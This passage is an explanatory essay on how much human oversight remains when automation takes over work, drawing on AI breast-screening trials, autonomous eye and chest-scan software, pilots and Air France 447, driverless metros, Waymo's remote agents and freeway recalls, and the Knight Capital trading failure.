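Good test results have misled hospitals before. In 1998 the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), approved software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, began paying for its use in 2001, and by 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of mammograms. By then, a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002 had found that doctors in the seven clinics that adopted the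 software carried out 20% more biopsies without detecting more cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra for it in 2018. The software was far weaker than today's AI, so its failure is a better reason to test current AI in real clinics than to expect it to fail.

Radiologists also do more than read scans. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, and the rest on work such as supervising scans, teaching, and discussing results with other doctors. Even if AI took over all of the interpretation, demand would need to grow by only 56% to keep the same number of radiologists busy. But a reader of Mousa's article pointed out that many radiologists now work remotely and do almost nothing but read scans, so the 36% figure may not be typical.

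Growth of that size has happened before. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, a Vancouver hospital found that its radiologists became 27% more productive at reading X-rays and 98% more productive at reading CT scans. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%. Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Cheaper and faster scanning probably contributed to both increases, as did an ageing population and wider insurance coverage, but nobody has separated their effects.

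American rules and insurers also favour keeping a doctor involved. The maker of a tool that assists a doctor mostly has to show the FDA that the tool works as well as similar ones already on the market. A tool that works without a doctor must also detect and reject scans it can't read, such as blurred ones. Medicare and Medicaid (the public scheme for people on low incomes) pay for a radiology scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Some malpractice insurers won't cover diagnoses that no physician has reviewed, because one software fault could harm thousands of patients.

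These rules clearly make it harder to remove the doctor, but they can't be the whole explanation. Sweden, Germany and Britain don't depend on Medicare payments, yet radiologists there still read almost every scan, and two usually read each breast screening examination. Because this doubles the work on examinations that are nearly all normal, breast screening is a natural place to try using fewer people.

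### Sweden's trial of one reader instead of two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested this in the Swedish national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the usual reading by two radiologists or AI-supported reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI-supported reading worked.

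A program called Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For the higher scores, the program could also mark suspicious areas, but the radiologists had to look at the images without the marks first. For about the riskiest 1%, they were instructed to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. In both groups, a radiologist could refer a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

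The trial's main question was about interval cancers, which appear between a normal screening result and the next screening and include those the readers missed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in The Lancet in January.

| | With AI, usually one radiologist | Without AI, two radiologists |
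|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

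Radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group, and the women in that group were no worse off on any of these measures. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but that is a difference of 11 cases and could easily be chance, so hospitals can't conclude that AI prevents them. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more. It narrowly did so, as the true rate with AI could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher.

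The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it came mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. If all of these would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, there should have been about 76 fewer interval cancers, not 11. Some would probably have been found at a later screening, and for those the benefit of early detection has yet to show. Others might never have caused harm, in which case treating them was unnecessary. Reassuringly, most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and none were of the slowest-growing non-invasive type. But the trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses, as *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) notes.

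MASAI compared AI-supported reading by fewer radiologists with standard reading by more. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial did not test AI reading alone. AI reduced the radiologists' reading by 44% but made none of the final decisions. Keeping one of the usual two readers for every examination limits the saving to about half, so MASAI was already close to the maximum.

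The remaining radiologist also did more than approve the AI's conclusions. Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the group that the AI rated most likely to have cancer. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 made. This doesn't prove that AI alone would do badly, because a programme without radiologists would choose a different threshold for recalling women.

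Radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues became no more accurate when they saw an AI's estimates, whereas those in MASAI detected more cancers. MASAI changed several things at once, so its results can't show which of them helped. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the AI's scores made radiologists more alert on risky scans and less likely to raise false alarms on safe ones. They also suggest that the radiologists learned over time, as the increase in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. The radiologists found out whether the women they recalled had cancer. If this is why they improved, it supports the tentative finding that people work better with AI when they get feedback.

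An earlier Swedish study did test AI without a first human reader. AI and two radiologists independently read the same mammograms, and the researchers compared what different combinations would have found. AI alone did about as well as two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. But the AI worked alone only in the first reading, and radiologists still met to decide whether to recall the women whose scans it had flagged.

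### From trial to routine use

Many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening, according to Lund University. Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, calls the barrier to starting "rather low", because a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems. Swedish screening is probably the clearest case in medicine of AI removing human work at scale after a randomised trial.

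Britain is running its own trial first. The EDITH trial (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) began recruiting in November 2026, at a cost of £10 million, and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). News reports often describe it as replacing one of the two readers with AI, but this will happen to only about a third of the women. The entry in the trial registry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets out three arrangements:

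- two human readers, as now;
- one human reader, with AI in place of the second;
- AI first, followed by one human reader if the risk is low and two if it is high, much as in MASAI.

Each of about 30 screening centres will use all three, switching between them by clinic day. At least one person will look at every image, and when readers disagree, people will make the final decision. The researchers will count at least one extra cancer found per 1,000 women as meaningful, and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000.

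Some evidence supports replacing the second reader with AI. Imperial College London reports that in a study of 115,973 past scans from the National Health Service (NHS), AI acting as second reader detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. But because the scans were old, no doctor had to decide what to do about the AI's findings.

Trials like these take so long that they keep people in place for years, whatever the result. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that EDITH was due to start in April 2025, but it started about nineteen months later. Recruitment should last until November 2028, and the researchers need about three more years to count interval cancers, by which time the AI systems in the trial will be old. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns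 that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### Scans that no doctor reads

Going from one reader to none is a bigger step than going from two to one, and regulators have allowed it only for narrow groups of patients. The best-known example is IDx-DR, which the FDA cleared in 2018 and which examines photographs of the back of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. Sánchez reports that in a trial with 900 people, it detected the disease in 87.2% of those who had it and correctly ruled it out in 90.7% of those who did not.

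Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease. At those rates, IDx-DR would refer about 174 of them to a specialist, along with 74 healthy patients. It would clear the other 752 without a doctor, including 26 who had the disease. This is exception handling within strict limits. Patients must be adults with no earlier diagnosis of the condition, and if a photograph is too poor, the software must stop and send the patient to a specialist. The manufacturer also agrees to cover damages caused by the software's mistakes if the clinic has followed these rules, which deals with the insurance problem.

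The test is permitted and Medicare pays for it, even though no physician reads the photograph, but use has been modest. Wu and co-authors searched American insurance claims up to June 2023 and found that AI tests for diabetic eye disease were one of only two kinds of medical AI with more than 10,000 claims. By comparison, more than 35 million Americans have diabetes. The test is often done in ordinary clinics where no specialist would have looked at the patient's eyes that day, so there it mainly adds a screening decision rather than replacing a specialist.

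In 2022 ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification to report chest X-rays without a radiologist if it finds nothing abnormal. Plesner and co-authors tested it on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It could have reported 120 of the X-rays alone, 28% of the normal ones but only 8% of the total. The share was small because most of the patients had abnormal X-rays and the software clears only those it rates as very likely normal. A hospital that used it would therefore still need nearly all of its radiologists' time.

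There is much more to gain in breast screening, because about 97% of mammograms are normal. Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discusses a study of 30,724 past examinations in Norway, where AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70%. A cut that large is possible only if no human reads some of the scans. The triage would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that the two radiologists found.

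If screening finds six cancers per 1,000 women, that is one missed cancer and about 8,600 fewer readings for roughly every 6,200 women. At a minute per reading, a programme that keeps its radiologists would use more than 140 hours of their time to find that one cancer. They might save more lives by spending those hours on patients who already have symptoms. The calculation leaves out cancers that the AI would find and the radiologists would miss.

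In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received the first European certification for AI that reports a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. At least one radiologist still reads every mammogram that the software doesn't classify as clearly normal. Each screening site has its own operating point, the confidence level the software must reach before it clears a mammogram. A stricter setting leaves more mammograms for radiologists to read but misses fewer cancers.

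A second system, called ATMON, checks whether the AI has become less reliable at a particular site. It tracks changes in the X-ray equipment, daily performance signals, and the site's cancer detection and recall rates. If any of these moves outside set limits, radiologists at the site go back to reading everything. Vara compares this to an autopilot that hands control back to the pilots. The arrangement resembles having a human on the loop, except that software does the monitoring.

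Such monitoring should catch a sudden drop in the AI's accuracy caused by a new scanner, but a gradual decline would be harder to detect. A site that screens 20,000 women a year might find 120 cancers, and chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about 11. If the AI began to miss one cancer in ten, the site would find 12 fewer, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. The missed cancers might not be discovered for another two years. ATMON must therefore rely heavily on indirect signals, and its value depends on how well they predict missed cancers.

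Vara cites its own study, PRAIM, as part of the evidence for its software. PRAIM covered 461,818 German women, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. It was not randomised, because radiologists chose when to use the AI. They also still read the scans that the AI labelled normal. The study is good evidence that the AI works as an assistant in everyday screening, but weaker evidence about leaving those scans unread.

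The certification is also weak evidence of actual use. More than 60% of Germany's organised breast screening runs on Vara's software, at over 250,000 screenings a month, but these figures cover the company's whole platform, which mostly works alongside radiologists. Vara writes that programmes "will not adopt autonomous triage in clinical practice tomorrow". National guidelines have to allow it first.

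### When doctors have to take over again

The safety of a system that hands work back to doctors depends on how well they perform without it. A 2025 study suggests that their unaided performance may get worse. It examined colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the share of patients in whom a doctor finds at least one is a common measure of skill.

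AI that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy raises the share of patients in whom doctors find adenomas while it is switched on. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which this share rose from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. The 2025 study looked at colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after.

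That is a fall of about a fifth among experienced doctors, and some of the most direct evidence for Catalini and colleagues' claim that people lose the ability to check work they no longer do. But it comes from a single before-and-after comparison, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. With 1,443 patients in total, the true fall could be anywhere from two to ten percentage points. The study also can't show whether the doctors lost skill or looked less carefully because they were used to being prompted, a habit that might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

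Even if the whole fall is real, AI could still be worth using. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 28% of patients before AI arrives, then in 37% with it and 22% without it. The doctor will find adenomas in more patients overall than before if the AI is used in more than 40% of colonoscopies. The fall in unaided detection matters most where the doctor is supposed to be the backup.

In breast screening, the number of readers could be as much of a problem as their skill. If AI clears half of a site's mammograms and the site then has to go back to having radiologists read them all, their workload at least doubles immediately. A programme that had cut its staff could not switch back without long delays for patients, so it would have to spend some of what it saves with AI on keeping enough radiologists available and in practice.

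## Operating records from airliners, metros and robotaxis

Airlines needed people who could take over from machines long before hospitals did. Failures on aircraft, metros and robotaxis can kill people, so public bodies investigate them and publish their findings. These records cover years of real service, which experiments can't. But they have no control group, because no airline flies the same route both with and without pilots.

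### From five people in the cockpit to two

A long-distance airliner of the late 1940s could have five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer, who looked after the engines and fuel. Clearer voice radio let the pilots do the talking, so airlines stopped carrying radio operators. Around 1970, instruments that work out an aircraft's position from its own movements began to replace the navigator. The flight engineer lasted until the early 1980s, when the Boeing 767 and Airbus A310 arrived with computers that monitored the engines and warned the pilots about faults.

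Crew rules and unions delayed some of this. Until 1965, U.S. rules required a flight engineer on any airliner above 80,000 pounds, even if the engineer had little to do. Boeing designed the 737 for two pilots, but the pilots' union persuaded several U.S. airlines to put a third person in the cockpit. That practice lasted until 1981, when a presidential task force concluded that two people could fly such aircraft safely. U.S. airlines must still have at least two pilots on every flight, so manufacturers could not sell them a one-pilot airliner.

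On a typical flight, the pilots take off by hand and switch on the autopilot within a few minutes. It then follows the route and heights they have entered. It can also land the aircraft in fog at suitably equipped airports, as autopilots have done with passengers aboard since 1965. The pilots are humans on the loop while the autopilot steers, but they still talk to air traffic control, route the aircraft around storms and decide what to do when something breaks.

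The next proposal is to have one pilot at the controls during the cruise. Long flights now carry three or four pilots so they can take turns resting. If one pilot could fly alone while another slept, two would be enough. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied the idea and concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could show it to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. A lone pilot might fall asleep or become ill without anyone noticing, and has no colleague to catch mistakes. The resting pilot needs time to become alert after waking. A toilet break would leave the controls unattended. EASA left open the possibility that better cockpits could solve these problems.

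Airlines also have less to gain from removing a pilot than a taxi company has from removing a driver. If a pilot costs $300 an hour and the aircraft carries 150 passengers, removing the pilot saves $2 per passenger per hour, which is small compared with the cost of even a slightly higher risk of a crash.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay mainly about industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why operating an automated system is difficult. Designers automate work because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they can't automate, including handling emergencies. The operator has to watch a machine that rarely fails, although attention fades after about half an hour. When the machine does fail, the operator has to take over suddenly, out of practice and with little idea of what has been happening.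 Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

Air France flight 447 is the best-known example. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and without reliable readings the autopilot switched itself off. The flight controls also changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, which is when the wings lose lift because the nose is too high.

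The aircraft was still flying normally, and the co-pilots needed to do little more than keep it level. Instead, the one flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot had switched off and didn't work out what was wrong in time. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the first fault, killing all 228 people aboard.

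The co-pilots had roughly 2,900 and 6,500 hours of flying experience, but airliners cruise on autopilot, so they can have spent very few of those hours flying by hand at that height. French investigators found that neither had been trained to fly manually at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. The stall warning also contributed. It stopped when the measured speed became very low and came back when the pilot lowered the nose, which made the right action seem wrong.

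Flying has become much safer since the days of the five-person cockpit, even as automation has increased. In 2024 the airline association IATA counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights. Bainbridge's argument explains the form that many of the remaining accidents take. Accident records also make people look worse than they are, because they seldom include a pilot who notices a wrong setting and corrects it. Regulators responded to accidents like this one by requiring more simulator practice in stalls and manual flying. Engineers responded by enabling some newer airliners to estimate their speed from other sensors, so pilots are less likely to have to take over.

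### Metros without drivers

Metro engineers grade automation by what staff on the train still do. At the second grade, a computer drives the train between stations, while a driver in the cab operates the doors and starts the train. At the third, no driver sits in the cab, but an attendant travels on the train. At the fourth, the train can run with no staff aboard.

Lille opened the first fully automatic metro in 1983. In 2018 the public transport association UITP counted 64 unattended lines in 42 cities, which made up about 7% of the world's metro track. The total has grown considerably since then. Riyadh alone opened six unattended lines, totalling 176 km, in December 2024 and January 2025.

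On an unattended line, the signalling system tracks every train and sets how far each one may go. If a train loses contact with the system, it brakes. Control room staff can see and talk to passengers, and other staff travel to trains that break down. Most importantly, the track is closed. It has no crossings or oncoming traffic, and on many lines glass doors along the platform keep passengers off it, so the computer doesn't have to predict what a child on the pavement will do. When something goes wrong, the computer can nearly always stop the train until help arrives.

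Serious accidents on driverless lines have been rare. In 1993 an unattended train in Osaka failed to stop at the end of the line, injuring more than 200 people. In 2019 a broken wire caused one in Yokohama to set off backwards and hit the buffers. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, an employee manually driving an empty train after a breakdown took it the wrong way and collided with an automatic train carrying 213 passengers. Serious accidents also happen with a driver aboard. In Washington in 2009, a train under automatic control ran into another that a faulty sensor had failed to detect. The operator braked too late, and nine people died.

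These cases can't show whether unattended metros are safer than other metros. Unattended lines are newer on average and more likely to have platform doors, so they might have fewer accidents even with drivers.

Some cities could automate their metros further but haven't. Trains on London's Victoria line have driven themselves between stations since 1968, but each still has a driver in the cab. The drivers' unions strongly oppose removing them, and Transport for London has estimated that converting the Underground would cost billions of pounds, partly because many tunnels have no walkway for passengers to escape along. London's Docklands Light Railway has never had drivers, but an attendant travels on each train. In New York, the transit authority tried running the largely automatic L line with one employee on each train instead of two, but in 2005 an arbitrator ruled that this broke its agreement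 with the union.

Crew-size rules for freight trains may depend little on accident data. In 2019 the US railroad regulator dropped a proposal to require two people on each train, saying the evidence did not show that one-person crews were less safe. In 2024, under a different president, it adopted a two-person requirement for most trains.

Old lines and union jobs don't always prevent full automation. Paris converted Line 1 of its metro, which opened in 1900, to unattended trains by the end of 2012. The operator fitted platform doors and moved the drivers to other work.

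### Who controls a Waymo

Robotaxis drive in ordinary traffic rather than on a closed track. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs cars with nobody at the wheel but also employs remote staff. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these agents don't watch the cars continuously or drive them. In ambiguous situations, the software sends them a request, for instance about how to pass an obstruction, and it can accept or reject the advice they give.

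This is exception handling with an unusual division of authority because, unlike the refund clerk, the agent doesn't make the final decision.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The fleet provided more than 400,000 rides a week, so agent time averaged less than two minutes per ride. By share of labour, Waymo has automated nearly all of the driving. The ratio counts all 3,000 cars, though not all are on the road at once, and it leaves out the people who clean, charge and retrieve them.

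A low ratio works only if the cars don't all need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but many sent requests for an agent to confirm this. The agents couldn't keep up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. The ordinary rate of requests is therefore a poor guide to how many agents a fleet needs.

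That rate has been hard to find. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes an investigation of seven American operators in early 2026. All of them relied on remote staff, and none would disclose how often those staff intervened. California's transport regulator has since published partial figures. According to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Waymo's cars made 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California between July and September, about one every 206 miles. The count may leave out requests that agents answer while a car keeps moving. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so for now the amount of help needed is growing in proportion to the miles driven.

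Markey's office also asked how long signals take to travel between cars and staff. A dash means that the report gives no figure.

| Operator | Typical one-way delay (milliseconds) | Longest delay reported (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 for US staff, 250 for overseas staff | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from car to staff, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
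| Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

At 65 mph, a car travels about 7 metres in 250 milliseconds, before the agent has begun to think. Remote staff therefore can't prevent most crashes, and the car has to be able to stop by itself. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars do so, typically by pulling over, if they can't reach an agent in time. Unlike the other companies, Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely, but only at up to 10 mph.

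Federal investigators found that a Waymo had illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it wrong information, although all seven companies said that their software would ignore dangerous advice. About half of Waymo's agents work overseas, and Markey's office asks whether this one had an American driving licence, but it presents no evidence that a licence would have helped. The case shows that a person who handles exceptions can introduce an error that the machine may fail to catch.

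### Do robotaxis crash less?

The latest peer-reviewed comparison is by Waymo's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. Their paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel. According to a summary by Human Progress, Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions and 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers in the same areas.

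Outside researchers found a smaller but still large difference. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers, who had 4.06.

The Waymo figure is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. Allowing for chance alone, the true difference could be from about 60% to 76%. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives Waymo a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. But Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles in Austin, a distance over which an average human driver might have had two or three such crashes.

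Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers.

The types of crash differ as well. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) classifies reports from all American operators of automated cars. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of these cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind.

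Jang also gives a reason to treat injury figures with caution. About half of the driverless cars that crashed had no passengers, and none had a driver, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injured someone. Removing the driver does spare that person from injury, but it doesn't show that the car drives better.

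Deaths are too rare for a precise comparison between robotaxis and human drivers. A little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads. Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). At the average American rate, only three or four deaths would be expected over that distance. The software also keeps changing, so data from the early miles may be of little use in judging today's cars.

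### Off the freeway again

None of the IIHS figures cover freeways, because Waymo didn't run driverless cars on them during the study, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025.

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix, according to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. On 18 May, seven more entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, driving between the cones. Waymo stopped using freeways, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software by 29 June. It told NHTSA that freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, though press reports date the return of passenger rides to late July.

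The update didn't solve the problem. Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo's cars had eleven more incidents in closed freeway lanes, according to recall documents described by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Nobody was hurt. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the DMV also cited a car that seemed to try to get around police who were slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, but it has yet to find a permanent fix.

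A fleet with a good average record can still have a dangerous weakness in one situation. Human drivers also wander into roadworks, but their habits vary. When thousands of cars run the same software, several can make the same mistake on the same night, though a successful correction reaches all of them within days.

Remote agents are a weak defence against this kind of mistake. Waymo's summer remedy included more remote help for cars that enter a construction zone, but nothing triggers a request for help if the car doesn't detect that a lane is closed. Exception handling at the refund desk has the same weakness.

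Waymo responded by reducing the area where it runs fully automated cars. Its driverless cars still provide more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, while Sataua reports that Waymo is testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. After an earlier recall over flooded roads, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its cars as a temporary fix, according to a letter from NHTSA. In both cases, the service stopped going to certain places, and passengers didn't get a human driver back.

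This has worked less well where a problem can occur on any street. Waymo updated its software in 2025 because its cars were starting to move again while school buses were still stopped. NHTSA has opened a new inquiry because most of the known violations happened after that update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

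### Why private cars kept the driver

Millions of private cars can steer, brake and keep their lane by themselves, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. On the engineering scale for cars, these systems are level two and Waymo is level four. IIHS notes that the two levels carry different risks, since supervising a level-two system is monotonous and many drivers trust it too much.

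In 2013 Google let employees use cars that drove themselves on freeways, as long as they paid attention. Cameras in the cars showed them putting on make-up, playing with their phones and falling asleep. Google gave up on sharing the driving and aimed to remove the driver entirely.

Carmakers had good reasons to keep the driver. Private drivers are unpaid, so removing them saves no wages, whereas a taxi company pays for a driver on every ride. A robotaxi can also spread the cost of its sensors over many more hours of use a day than a private car. And if a driver has to supervise, the manufacturer can sell a system that handles most roads and leave the rest to the customer, who usually also takes responsibility for crashes. Waymo has to handle everything itself, but it can choose where to operate.

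The California State Assembly counts 36 companies with a permit to test automated cars with a driver and six with a permit to test without one. Many of the 36 may never move beyond this stage, so testing with a driver doesn't always lead to removing the driver.

### A safe way to stop

Airliners, metros and robotaxis all work within limits. Metro trains have their own track, robotaxis keep to areas and conditions the company has chosen, and airliners fly between known airports under air traffic control. Only airliners still need people aboard, and the best explanation is what happens when the automation can't continue.

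| | Metro | Robotaxi | Airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the automation can't continue | The train brakes | The car pulls over or stops | Pilots fly to an airport |
| Who helps | Control room and travelling staff | Remote agents and roadside crews | The people already aboard |
| Staff needed aboard | None on unattended lines | None | At least two pilots |

A train that stops in a tunnel inconveniences its passengers, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. A car can stop on a freeway, but it becomes a hazard if it stops in a fast lane. Since 2020, some small aircraft have had a button that partly solves this problem by making the aircraft select an airport and land itself if the pilot collapses. If regulators trusted such a system on airliners, the case for a second pilot would be weaker, but the system would still need working sensors, which flight 447 lacked.

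One organisation is also responsible for each system and can change it quickly. Waymo owns every car it recalled, so it could update them all or take them off freeways without waiting for individual owners to bring them in. In California, police can now cite the company for its cars' traffic violations, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Officials can also order its fleet out of an emergency area within two minutes.

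An AI agent in an office can often stop safely too, by leaving a refund unpaid until a clerk looks at it. As with the cars in the closed lanes, the difficulty is recognising that it should stop, and it has to do so before it sends the money.

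## Decision records from trading, lending and content moderation

Online platforms in the European Union report removing or restricting posts, accounts and product listings about 21 million times a day, according to the European Commission. Stock markets and consumer lenders also make huge numbers of small decisions. All three industries keep electronic records, which can show how often a machine decided alone. But most of these records measure only the share of decisions made this way, which is easy to inflate.

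### How machines took over the trading floor

Until the early 2000s, people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange handled most trades in the stocks listed there. Each stock had a specialist, who matched buyers with sellers and traded with their firm's money when one side was missing. Specialists earned part of their income from the spread, the gap between the prices at which someone can buy and sell a share at the same moment.

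Electronic markets could do this much faster. A US rule that took effect in 2007 meant brokers no longer had to wait for a better price on the floor if a person had to respond to the order. In January 2005 the exchange handled 79% of trading in its listed shares and took about ten seconds to fill a small order. By October 2009 it took less than a second, but its share of trading had fallen to 25%. In 2008 it replaced the specialists with "designated market makers", whose algorithms do most of the quoting. Roughly 5,000 people worked on the floor in the 1990s, and several hundred by 2020.

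Spreads also fell sharply, though not only because of automation. In 2001 the exchange began to quote prices in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar, which cut the minimum spread from 6.25 cents to 1 cent. To separate the two effects, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld studied the exchange's gradual introduction of automatic quote updates in 2003. They found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, mainly for large companies.

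The people still on the floor seem to be useful. In March 2020 the exchange closed its floor because of the pandemic and ran entirely on computers for two months. Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch found that trading became more expensive and prices less accurate, especially around the opening and closing auctions, when the exchange has to find one price for a large and complicated set of orders. Away from the floor, people write the trading programs, negotiate very large trades and decide how much risk the programs may take.

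### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was one of the firms whose computers had taken over from specialists. In 2012 it oversaw trading in 524 stocks on the New York exchange, according to AP. That July it made a mistake while installing new code in the system that sent its orders to market. On 1 August the new code set off an old, defective function that could not detect when an order had been filled, so the system kept sending more orders.

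The SEC (2013), the US markets regulator, found that Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. A group of investors saved it from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a rival, Getco, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*.

The average loss was only about $115 per order. Knight was sending almost 1,500 orders a second, so a person approving one per second would have taken 46 days to get through them all. Staff had a chance to prevent the loss before the market opened, when an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them.

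A limit on the whole system would have worked better. US rules already required brokers to have controls against duplicate orders and orders that exceed a preset capital limit, as a legal note on Mondaq explains. But Knight did not compare the orders leaving its system with those coming in, and it had not linked the account that received the trades to its automatic controls on total exposure. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so a control that stopped the system after one minute would have prevented nearly all of the damage. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, lists controls that halt a malfunctioning system among the lessons for other brokers.

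After the crash of October 1987, exchanges applied the same idea to the whole market by introducing circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices fall too far. Under the current US rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% limit stopped trading four times in March 2020. Individual shares have their own price limits. Nobody approves each trade, but people get time to think when trading as a whole looks abnormal. A market-wide breaker would not have stopped Knight, because the index hardly moved that day, so firms need their own limits too.

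### Approve, decline or refer

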